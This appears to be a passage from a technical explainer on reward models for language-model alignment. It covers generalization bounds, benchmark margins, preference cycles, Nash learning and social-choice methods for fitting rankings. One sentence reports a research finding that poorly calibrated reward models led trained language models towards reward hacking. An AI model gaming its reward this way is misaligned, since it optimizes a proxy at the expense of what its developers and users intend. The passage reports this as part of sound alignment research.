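The number of test pairs needed grows only with the logarithm of K. For a margin of two points, testing one model takes about 4,600 pairs, the best of 120 about 10,600, and the best of a million about 21,900. The next table gives the margins for several benchmarks, using the 120 models Malik and colleagues trained as the example.

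| Benchmark | Test cases | Margin for one model | Margin for the best of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 620 | 5.5 points | 8.3 points |
| RewardBench 2, without Ties | 1,763 | 3.2 points | 4.9 points |
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 2.5 points | 3.8 points |
| PPE, human preferences | 16,038 | 1.1 points | 1.6 points |

These margins apply to new prompts and responses of the same kind as the benchmark's, but not to other kinds, such as the responses of a language model partway through training.

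### Fitting weights to the data

When a developer fits the weights to the same pairs that measure accuracy, there are infinitely many candidates, so ln K is infinite. Weight vectors that order every pair in the data the same way have the same accuracy on that data, so the number of patterns, which is finite, replaces K.

Agarwal and colleagues count the patterns a family of models can produce on pooled good and bad responses. Each weight vector produces a table with a row for each of the m good responses and a column for each of the n bad ones. An entry is 1 if the good response beats the bad one, 0 if it loses and ½ if they tie. The *bipartite rank-shatter coefficient* r(m, n) is the largest number of different tables the family can produce for any choice of m good and n bad responses. The tables ignore the order within each group, so r(m, n) can be much smaller than the number of rankings.

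Their bound says that the chance that any member of the family has a measured accuracy ε or more away from its true accuracy is at most

4 · r(2m, 2n) · e^(−mnε² / 8(m + n)).

The true accuracy depends on unseen responses, so the proof replaces it with the accuracy on an imaginary second sample of the same size. The two samples together hold 2m good and 2n bad responses, and the family produces at most r(2m, 2n) tables on them. The rest of the proof follows the argument for K models, with tables in place of models.

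For a linear head with one feature, r is 3 however many responses there are, because the weight can only be positive, negative or zero. For d features, Agarwal and colleagues prove that r(m, n) is at most (2emn/d)^d, where e is about 2.718. When d is 2, counting regions directly gives a smaller bound. The mn good–bad pairs give mn lines through the origin, which cut the plane into at most 2mn sectors separated by 2mn rays. Adding the sectors, the rays and the origin gives at most 4mn + 1 tables when mn is at least 2. With 100 good and 100 bad responses this is 40,001, while the general formula gives about 740 million.

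Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, use the VC dimension instead of a pattern count. They train a small group of k reward models whose split on each pair should match the split among raters, and ask how far the group's error on the training pairs can be from its error on new ones. For a linear head on frozen features, the VC dimension v is the number of features, as shown earlier. Their bound on the gap between the two errors is, apart from a small term for the confidence level,

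√(2v′ ln(eN/v′) / N), where v′ = 20(v + 1)k · ln(2(v + 1)k).

### When the bounds are too loose to use

For one linear head with 4,096 features, v′ is about 740,000, and Halpern and colleagues' bound on the squared error would need about 1.2 billion pairs to fall to 0.1. Their datasets have between 3,217 and 263,256 pairs, so for heads of this size the theorem shows that learning is possible in principle but doesn't give a useful error bound for datasets like theirs.

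Agarwal and colleagues say their bound is too loose for quantitative predictions. They trained linear ranking functions with 16 features on up to about 600 examples. With 300 good and 300 bad examples and 99% confidence, the bound allows the measured accuracy to be off by 3.2, although accuracy lies between 0 and 1. The guaranteed accuracy was therefore below zero, while the trained functions ranked between 75% and 90% of new pairs correctly. The guaranteed accuracy did rise with the amount of data in the same way as the real accuracy, and they recommend using the bound to predict that trend. Guaranteeing a margin of 0.1 with 16 features would take about 700,000 good and 700,000 bad examples.

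Much of this comes from loose constants in the bound. With one feature and 1,000 responses of each kind, the uniform bound gives a margin of 30 points at 95% confidence. A one-feature head has only three behaviours, and treating them as three fixed models reduces the margin to 7 points. With many features, rounding the weights helps in the same way, because it leaves a finite number of models. A head with 4,096 weights of 16 bits has at most 2^65,536 settings, so ln K is about 45,400, and a margin of 10 points requires about 2.3 million pairs. That is far more than most preference datasets contain, but comparable in size to the largest.

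Better constants cannot remove the rest of the gap, because these bounds hold for every possible source of labels, including coin flips. A head with at least as many independent features as pairs fits coin flips perfectly and still gets half of the new pairs wrong, so any guarantee of this kind must be uninformative in that case. In practice, a developer avoids the problem by testing the trained head on a few thousand held-out pairs, which restores the margin for a finished model.

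### Choosing which comparisons to ask for

The shrinking share of open comparisons can also reduce raters' work, since nobody needs to ask about a comparison that earlier answers already determine. Jamieson and Nowak use this in a procedure that adds the responses one at a time in random order. It sends a pair of new and old responses to a rater only if the earlier answers leave the outcome open, and otherwise fills in the answer from them.

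For example, a linear head can express 12 rankings of the four responses A, B, C and D. The rater first compares A with B and then B with C. If the rater prefers A to B and B to C, or the reverse in both cases, the order of the first three is settled. D can then be in any of four places, and two more questions find the right one. Otherwise, comparing A with C settles the order of the three, which also determines D's place. Eight of the rankings take four questions and four take three. If the 12 rankings are equally likely, the average is 3.67 questions, the lowest any procedure can achieve. Without the features, there are 24 possible rankings, and a rater needs at least 4.6 questions on average.

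The saving grows quickly with the number of responses. Jamieson and Nowak show that when k responses are already in order and k is much larger than d, a comparison between one of them and the next response is open with probability of order d/k². Adding that response therefore takes about d/k questions on average, up to a constant factor. Ordering all n responses takes on the order of d log n questions, compared with about n log₂ n for sorting responses with no known structure.

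They proved this under two conditions:

- The responses have known positions in d dimensions, in general position, and the rater ranks them by distance from a fixed but unknown ideal point.
- Every answer agrees with that ranking.

The average also depends on every expressible ranking being equally likely. Some layouts have cells with n − 1 walls even in two dimensions, and confirming a ranking in such a cell takes at least n − 1 questions. Frozen features meet the requirement of known positions, but training the whole network does not, because the positions move.

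Jamieson and Nowak simulated ranking 100 random points in a cube with up to 100 dimensions. Their procedure never used more than twice the minimum number of questions, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible rankings. With ten dimensions, the minimum is about 100 questions, so the procedure needed at most about 200. Ranking 100 responses when any order is possible takes at least 525 questions, and asking about every pair takes 4,950.

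Picking pairs at random loses nearly all of the saving if the aim is the exact ranking. Each cell has at least d walls, and the ranking stays uncertain until a rater has compared the pair corresponding to each wall. The probability that m randomly chosen pairs out of N include d particular ones is about (m/N)^d. With ten dimensions and 100 responses, a 50% chance of identifying the ranking requires at least about 4,600 of the 4,950 pairs. Preference datasets usually contain a random sample of pairs, which can still give a nearly correct ranking.

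Raters make mistakes, and Jamieson and Nowak treat two kinds separately. If each answer is wrong independently with probability p, the procedure can put each open question to R raters and take the majority. It then finds the exact ranking with probability at least

1 − 2n · log₂ n · e^(−(1 − 2p)²R / 2).

For 100 responses and raters who are wrong 20% of the time, a 95% guarantee takes 57 votes on each question.

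A person may repeat the same mistake each time they are asked, in which case asking again doesn't help. Two rankings that differ in one pair then cannot be told apart with a probability above 1 − p. The procedure instead decides between two responses by comparing both with others that probably lie between them. It aims for a ranking with few errors and uses on the order of d(log n)² questions.

They tested this version on human judgements of how similar 100 audio signals are. In two dimensions, it used 14.5% of the comparisons on average and disagreed with 31% of the judgements. The best two-dimensional placement, built from all the data, disagreed with 23%. In three dimensions, the method used 18.5% of the comparisons and disagreed with 29% of the judgements, while the best placement disagreed with 21%. So more than a fifth of the judgements did not fit the assumed geometry, and using fewer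 comparisons added about eight points of error.

### Similar scores, different models

The counts show that reward models can agree on a benchmark and disagree on other responses. Several experiments have tested whether real reward models do this. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) attributes the disagreement to limited preference data, which cannot distinguish the true reward function from incorrect ones.

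Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) ran the experiment closest to the linear case in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*. They partly trained a reward model based on Gemma-2B, a small open model, on about 50,000 preference pairs. They then froze the network, attached nine more linear heads with 2,048 weights each, and trained all ten heads for half a pass over the same data. On the preferred responses in four parts of RewardBench, the variance of the ten scores for each response averaged more than 4. The score gap between the preferred and rejected responses also varied across heads, so the heads differ by more than a constant.

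The heads' disagreement about gaps does not show that they rank responses differently, because doubling a head's weights doubles every gap without changing any ranking. Banerjee and colleagues do not report how often the heads disagree about which response is better. The disagreement about gaps may also come largely from stopping training early. With frozen features the Bradley–Terry loss is convex, so full training would normally bring all ten heads to the same weights unless some head fits every pair.

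In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) compared the rankings of nine reward models from the top 20 of the RewardBench leaderboard, plus the best one with two billion parameters. Each model scored every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", about 128,000 answers for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma. The rankings differed starkly, even between models from the same developer, and Christian and colleagues conclude that such models are not interchangeable. Most of these answers are word fragments, bits of code or symbols that no rater ever judged, so the test is far outside the training data.

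Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measured accuracy on the responses that matter in training, those written by the language model itself. They trained five reward models on data that differed in how many prompts came with responses from that language model, Pythia-2.8B. A strong existing reward model, ArmoRM, played the part of the human raters. Three of the five had nearly the same accuracy on the standard dataset:

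| Prompts with the language model's own responses | Accuracy on the standard dataset | Accuracy on the language model's responses | Variance of the rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.8% | 64.0% | 0.555 |
| 25% | 75.4% | 61.6% | 0.438 |
| 0% | 76.2% | 58.7% | 0.314 |

The reward model with the highest standard accuracy had the lowest accuracy of the three on the language model's own responses. Razin and colleagues then trained Pythia three times with each reward model and found that reward models with high standard accuracy but low accuracy on Pythia's responses guided training poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

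Razin and colleagues also built a reward model that ranks every response exactly as ArmoRM does but with smaller gaps between the rewards. It is perfectly accurate by definition, yet the language model improved much more slowly with it than with less accurate reward models. Training changes the language model according to how far apart the rewards of its likely responses are, and they prove that when the variance of these rewards is low, progress is slow whatever the reward model's accuracy. After one pass of training, the correlation with the true improvement was 0.83 for the variance and −0.51 for standard accuracy. These correlations come from only six reward models, including the perfectly accurate one with low variance, so the negative correlation is weak evidence about reward models in general.

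Among four public reward models with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9, the one that produced the largest true improvement also varied by language model, so a single leaderboard cannot identify the best reward model for every language model.

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 13 reward models, four language models and three runs of each combination. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the language model's improvement was below 0.4 for every language model and sometimes negative. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted improvement even less well than accuracy on the training prompts did.

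Their explanation is that some ranking errors do more harm than others. If a reward model ranks a bad response above a good one but scores both below the language model's current average, training makes both less likely, and the error hardly matters. An error among high-scoring responses can train the language model towards the wrong one. An accuracy measure that ignores harmless errors usually predicted the improvement better, but its correlation with the improvement also did not exceed 0.4.

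Two rewards can lead to different trained models even if they never rank two responses in opposite orders. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two formatting constraints. One reward gave half a point for each constraint met, and the other gave one point only if the response met both. The two never rank responses in opposite orders, but the stricter one ties many that the other separates. When one constraint was much easier at the start of training, the model trained with half points could end up learning only that one, while the model trained with the stricter reward could learn both.

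*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) ranks reward models by how well they follow individual users' preferences. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.26 with the results of best-of-n sampling and 0.37 with those of PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Two other personalised benchmarks had correlations of at most 0.14. A ranking of six models can produce all of these values, and with so few models, correlations of this size easily arise by chance.

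Accuracy should matter most for best-of-n sampling, which depends only on which response ranks first. Razin and colleagues note that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this use. Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores are a strong signal for best-of-n sampling, but they describe a high score as necessary but not sufficient for reinforcement learning. They advise developers to reuse a high-scoring reward model's training recipe in their own set-up rather than simply download the top-ranked model.

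## When the ranking people want cannot be produced

A reward model can fail to produce the ranking people want for three reasons. The majority preferences may form a cycle, so that no scores fit them. The majority may have a clear ranking, but no weights on the model's features produce it. Or some weights would produce the ranking, but others that produce a different ranking have a lower training loss. More data of the same kind fixes none of these problems.

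### Majorities that form a cycle

Suppose three raters rank three responses in the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each rater is consistent, but the group's preferences form a loop called a Condorcet cycle.

Liu and colleagues proved that cycles are the only obstacle when each response has its own free score. They also studied how often cycles occur. For three responses, they randomly chose the share of people who held each of the six possible rankings. About 6% of the resulting groups had a cycle.

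Cycles are more likely in larger sets of responses. If three raters each choose a ranking at random, any given three responses form a cycle with probability 1/18. If n responses are divided into separate groups of three, the rankings within different groups are independent, so the chance that no group contains a cycle is (17/18)^(n/3). The probability of at least one cycle is therefore at least about 44% for 30 responses and 99.7% for 300.

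Liu and colleagues prove that, with three or more raters, the probability of a majority cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. They extend this to the Luce model, in which every response has a weight and a rater picks first place with probability proportional to the weights, then picks each later place the same way from the responses that remain. The proof requires the weights to stay between two fixed bounds however many responses there are, so no response can be overwhelmingly better than the others. This assumption is doubtful when some answers to a prompt are plainly wrong. The criterion is also strict, since one cycle among 1,000 responses counts as a failure even if a ranking could match nearly every majority.

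Evidence from real preferences is mixed. *TASTE* measured how often designers' rankings formed cycles on nine aspects of graphic design. Random rankings would form a cycle 21.1% of the time. All nine observed rates were at or below that level, though five were not individually distinguishable from it. If the designers belonged to opposing camps, cycles should be more common than chance. The paper concludes that they share a weak common order with individual noise, which a single score per response can represent.

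Cycles seem to appear more readily when the "voters" are different criteria. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters that rank language models. It found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. A subject counted if any three of the six measures produced a cycle, so the result shows that cycles exist in most subjects but not that they are frequent.

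One remedy is to separate the groups whose preferences conflict. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) does this for language models' own choices. Across repeated questions, a model may choose A over B, B over C and C over A because its answers mix several consistent orders. Fitting a mixture of orders can recover them, much as a personalised reward model gives each user separate weights.

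### Learning preferences without scores

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* instead trains a model to estimate the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one response to another. A language model then plays a game against another version of itself, with its estimated probability of winning as the reward. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, which here is a mix of responses that no other mix beats more than half the time.

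The paper illustrates the difference with three groups of people. The first prefers B to A, the second prefers A to C, and the third prefers C to B. Each group is indifferent about the other pairs. If the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, B beats A 65% of the time, A beats C 67.5% of the time, and C beats B 67.5% of the time. A Bradley–Terry reward model gives A a slightly higher score than the others, so a language model that fully maximizes the reward always answers A. At the equilibrium, the language model answers A and B 35% of the time each and C 30%.

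If the shares change to 37%, 31.5% and 31.5%, the reward model switches to B, and the language model changes its answer completely. The equilibrium changes only slightly, to 31.5% each for A and B and 37% for C.

Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, if one response wins a majority against each of the others, the only equilibrium is to give that response every time, even if the others form a cycle. Under the Luce model, the probability that such a response exists approaches zero as the number of responses n grows. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it falls like 1/√n for three raters, and the rate approaches 1/n for large odd numbers of raters.

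Pairwise models can also be unable to express people's preferences. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) built test data in which three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats them all. A model that learns only that the fourth response wins gets three of the six pairs right and guesses the other three, for an accuracy of 75% on average. A reward model can get at most five of the six right. Two pairwise models first reached 75% and then rose towards 100% as they learned the cycle, but a two-dimensional version of one of them, the general preference model (GPM), did not learn it.

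A two-dimensional GPM cannot represent a fourth response that beats all three responses in a cycle. It gives each response an arrow from the origin, and one response beats another if its arrow lies less than half a turn clockwise of the other's. The arrows of three responses in a cycle must therefore go all the way round the circle, but the arrows of the responses that a fourth one beats must all lie within the half-turn counterclockwise of its own.

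### A majority ranking that the features rule out

Even without a cycle, the features may not allow the majority's ranking. The earlier triangle example, with A = (3, 0), B = (0, 3), C = (0, 0) and M = (1, 1), shows this with only three raters. Their rankings are

- A, M, B, C, which the weights (3, 1) produce
- B, M, A, C, which the weights (1, 3) produce
- C, M, A, B, which the weights (−1, −1.1) produce.

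M beats each of the other responses by two votes to one. Majorities also prefer A to B and C, and B to C, so the majority ranking is M, A, B, C. A linear head can express each rater's ranking but not the majority ranking, because M lies inside the triangle and no linear head can put it first.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example with seven responses and three features. Its framework, *linear social choice*, assumes that each rater ranks the responses by a linear reward with their own weights. The task is to combine these rankings into one that a linear reward can also produce.

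### Adding a correction to each response

Nasipuri and colleagues measure how far the wanted ranking is from an expressible one. They give each response a a correction eₐ, so its reward becomes w·xₐ + eₐ. Corrections alone could produce any ranking, so the method looks for the smallest ones that work. It minimizes the total size of the corrections, |e₁| + … + |eₙ|, subject to

w·(xₐ − x_b) + eₐ − e_b ≥ η

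for every pair in which a majority prefers a to b. Here η is the required margin, and each weight must lie between −1 and 1. This is a linear programme, like the earlier test for a single ranking.

In the triangle, adding a correction of 2η to M is enough. With η = 0.3 and weights (0.2, 0.1), the linear rewards of A, B, C and M are 0.6, 0.3, 0 and 0.3. Adding 0.6 to M raises its reward to 0.9 and produces the order M, A, B, C with equal gaps. No smaller total correction works. Because 3M = A + B + C, the linear rewards cancel in 3r(M) − r(A) − r(B) − r(C). This expression must be at least 6η, so the corrections have to supply all of it, and each correction contributes at most three times its size.

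If the majorities form a cycle, the method first sorts the responses by how many others beat them and removes every majority preference that goes against this order. A unanimous preference always survives this step. If everyone prefers a to b, then b loses to a and to every response that beats a, so b has more defeats than a. The corrected rewards therefore respect all unanimous preferences. They also give the highest reward to any response that beats every other.

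The total correction is at most η · ⌊n²/4⌋. Setting all the weights to zero and using only corrections to space the responses η apart around zero reaches this bound. Nasipuri and colleagues also construct responses whose features are so close together that the weights can supply at most half of each required gap, so the total must be at least half the bound. Because the bound shrinks with η, the size of the corrections relative to η is more informative than the total alone.

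### Corrections do not carry over to new responses

Each correction applies to one response in the training data, and a correction for a new response cannot be calculated from the features. The deployed model scores new responses with the weights alone, so it is still an ordinary linear head.

The weights that need the smallest corrections may also rank the responses poorly without those corrections. In an example from the paper, four responses P, Q, R and S have a single feature with values −3, −2, −1 and 60, and the wanted order is R, Q, S, P. With η = 1, the total correction is smallest, at 3.03, when the weight is −0.016. Without corrections, this weight gives the order P, Q, R, S, which gets four of the six pairs wrong. A positive weight gets only two wrong but needs larger corrections, because it puts S far above the others.

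Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a penalty for each pair whose linear rewards alone fall short of the margin, proportional to the shortfall. In the example, a large penalty makes the weight positive and raises the total correction to 4.95.

In the 500-question experiment mentioned earlier, they compared the method with a Bradley–Terry baseline. The data come from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that writes statements to help groups find common ground. For each question, five people had ranked four statements. They took 768-dimensional features from a sentence encoder and also reduced them to fewer dimensions. All the results below use uncorrected weights.

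| Features | Pairs in the wrong order, new method | Pairs in the wrong order, Bradley–Terry | Unanimous pairs reversed, new method | Unanimous pairs reversed, Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 23.48% | 25.71% | 9.26% | 8.34% |
| 250 | 20.60% | 23.91% | 8.04% | 6.29% |
| 500 | 13.31% | 20.50% | 5.07% | 3.34% |
| 768 | 1.39% | 17.51% | 0.44% | 2.24% |

With all 768 features, the new method cut the error from 17.51% to 1.39%, removing about 92% of the baseline's errors. The paper calls this a 16.12% reduction, but the drop is 16.12 percentage points. With 150 to 500 features, the new method made fewer errors overall than Bradley–Terry but reversed more unanimous preferences.

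These errors were measured on the pairs used to train the weights. By the earlier count for groups of four, a head with 768 features has about a 50% chance of fitting 400 of the 500 questions perfectly even if the rankings are random. The experiment therefore shows that the new method fits the training data better, but not that it ranks new responses better, which was the purpose of dropping the corrections.

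The comparison may also favour the new method. The Bradley–Terry loss fits the share of votes on each pair, while the table counts majority preferences, which the new method targets directly. The baseline's optimizer also ran for at most 100 steps, which may not have been enough to find the best weights.

### How training can reverse a unanimous preference

Ge and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry fit can rank one response above another that every rater prefers, even when some weights would agree with the majority on every pair. Their construction uses three responses and a near-copy of each. The table shows a numerical version.

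| Response | Features | Reward with the fitted weights (0.42, 0.09) | Reward with the weights (1, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 0.93 | 6 |
| A′ | (1.9, 1) | 0.89 | 5.9 |
| B | (1, 1) | 0.51 | 5 |
| B′ | (0.9, 1) | 0.47 | 4.9 |
| C′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | −0.04 | 0.1 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Two thirds of the raters rank the responses A, A′, B, B′, C′, C, the order that the weights (1, 4) give. The other third rank them C′, C, B′, B, A′, A, the order that the weights (−1, 0) give. All the raters prefer C′ to C, but when every rater compares every pair, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest at weights of about (0.42, 0.09), which put C above C′.

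Minimizing the total loss can mean ordering one pair wrongly to fit the others better. If the weights are w₁ and w₂, the gap between A and B is w₁ and the gap between B and C is w₁ + w₂. Two thirds of raters prefer the first response in each pair, so the loss is lower when the gaps are similar and w₂ is small. C′ scores above C only if w₂ is more than twice w₁, which would make the second gap more than three times the first. Of the 15 pairs, only C′ and C would be fitted better with such a large w₂, and their features are so similar that even ordering them correctly would barely lower their part of the loss.

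Apart from trivial cases, the theorem covers any convex loss that grows as the wrong response's reward advantage increases, including the hinge and exponential losses. In the construction, the two responses in the wrong order are nearly identical, which limits the harm. But such reversals also happen in practice, affecting 2.24% of the unanimous pairs in the Habermas Machine data when all 768 features are used.

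Bradley–Terry training does not reverse unanimous preferences if every response has its own free score and raters compare every pair equally often. Ge and colleagues cite a result that the fitted ranking then follows the Borda count, which orders responses by their average win rate. If everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response has the higher average win rate.

The Borda count can still contradict the majority. Suppose 51% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and 49% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others with 51% of the votes, and everyone prefers B to C, so the majority ranking is A, B, C. But the average win rates are 51% for A, 74.5% for B and 24.5% for C, so Bradley–Terry training puts B first. Whether this is a mistake is debatable, since 49% of raters put A last and nobody puts B last.

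### Choosing an expressible ranking by vote

Ge and colleagues considered training on the majority's choice for each pair instead of on individual votes. This recovers the majority ranking whenever a linear reward can express it. But they prove that any method using only the majority choices sometimes contradicts a unanimous preference, because it can't distinguish a bare majority from unanimity.

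Their solution builds on the Copeland rule, which scores a response by the number of others it beats in majority votes. The method fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it finds the remaining responses that some weights can put there while keeping the places already filled and respecting every unanimous preference, then picks the one with the highest Copeland score. It checks each candidate with a linear programme, so ranking n responses takes on the order of n² programmes.

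In the triangle, M has the highest Copeland score but cannot come first, so A does. M can then come second, followed by B and C. The resulting ranking, A > M > B > C, contradicts only the majority that prefers M to A. For the six responses in the table, the rule gives the majority ranking, with C′ above C.

The method assumes that each rater's ranking is expressible. This guarantees that some weights respect all the unanimous preferences, since any single rater's weights do. Nasipuri and colleagues object that a developer cannot check this assumption without collecting complete rankings. The assumption is also strong when the responses far outnumber the features, because most rankings are then not expressible. If no weights respect all the unanimous preferences, the method cannot even choose a response for first place, whereas the linear programme with corrections always has a solution.

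Ge and colleagues found that the expressible ranking that disagrees with the fewest of the raters' votes can also reverse a unanimous preference.

Replacing the linear reward with a polynomial in the features does not solve the problem in general. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that for any fixed degree, some set of responses and raters causes the same failures. A polynomial reward is a linear reward on more features, namely products of the original ones. A quadratic reward does fix the error in the six-response example, because adding (x₂ − 1) times a linear function can change the rewards of C and C′ separately without affecting the other four responses, which all have x₂ = 1.

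They also show that training respects unanimous preferences if the differences between compared responses point evenly in all directions in feature space, although it can still contradict the majority. A developer would need to control which pairs raters see to arrange this. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* shows that a reward model's scores depend on which responses were in its training data, while a model that compares pairs of responses depends on this much less.

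### Whether more expressible rankings are always better

Dong and colleagues argue that richer features can hurt a reward model as well as help it. They measure the *excess loss*, or how much worse the reward model predicts raters' choices than a model given every true win rate, and split it into two parts. The *embedding loss* comes from responses that the features do not distinguish. The *agreement cost* arises when the features do distinguish the responses but no set of scores can match the preferences among them.

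Their example is the earlier cycle in which each of three responses beats the next two thirds of the time. If the responses have the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), a model that uses only the first feature cannot distinguish the first response from the third. Averaged over these two, the win rate against the second response is one half, so the averaged preferences contain no cycle. The agreement cost is zero and the embedding loss is 0.057 per pair. With both features, the model distinguishes all three responses, so the embedding loss is zero. But its best fit to the cycle gives all three the same score, and the agreement cost is 0.057.

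The total is the same in both cases. Adding features cannot raise the lowest achievable excess loss if the larger model can still compute everything the smaller one could, because it can then reproduce the smaller model's rewards. More features move the loss from one part to the other and may reduce the total.

Dong and colleagues nevertheless report that the total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of features, on synthetic data and on real preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. In the synthetic experiments, each set of features contained the previous one, so any increase in the loss as features were added must come from how they fitted the rewards. They also simulated ten rounds in which each new reward shifted the responses towards higher scores and the next reward was trained on the shifted responses. The total excess loss grew from round to round.

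However, a lower loss does not always mean a better ranking. In the example where 51% of raters prefer A, B, C and 49% prefer B, C, A, suppose the reward model has one feature, with values 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C. It can express only the order A, B, C and its reverse. Bradley–Terry training gives the feature a weight of about 0.36, which produces the majority ranking. A model with a free score for each response can express all six rankings and reaches a lower loss. But its scores are about 0 for A, 0.71 for B and −0.80 for C, so it ranks B above A, while the majority prefers A.

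Extra flexibility can therefore move a trained model away from the majority ranking, even on the responses it trained on. It also leaves the order of new responses less determined, as the earlier counts show. But if the features rule out the ranking people want, as in the triangle, changing the loss or the voting rule won't produce it. The model then needs different features or a nonlinear reward.
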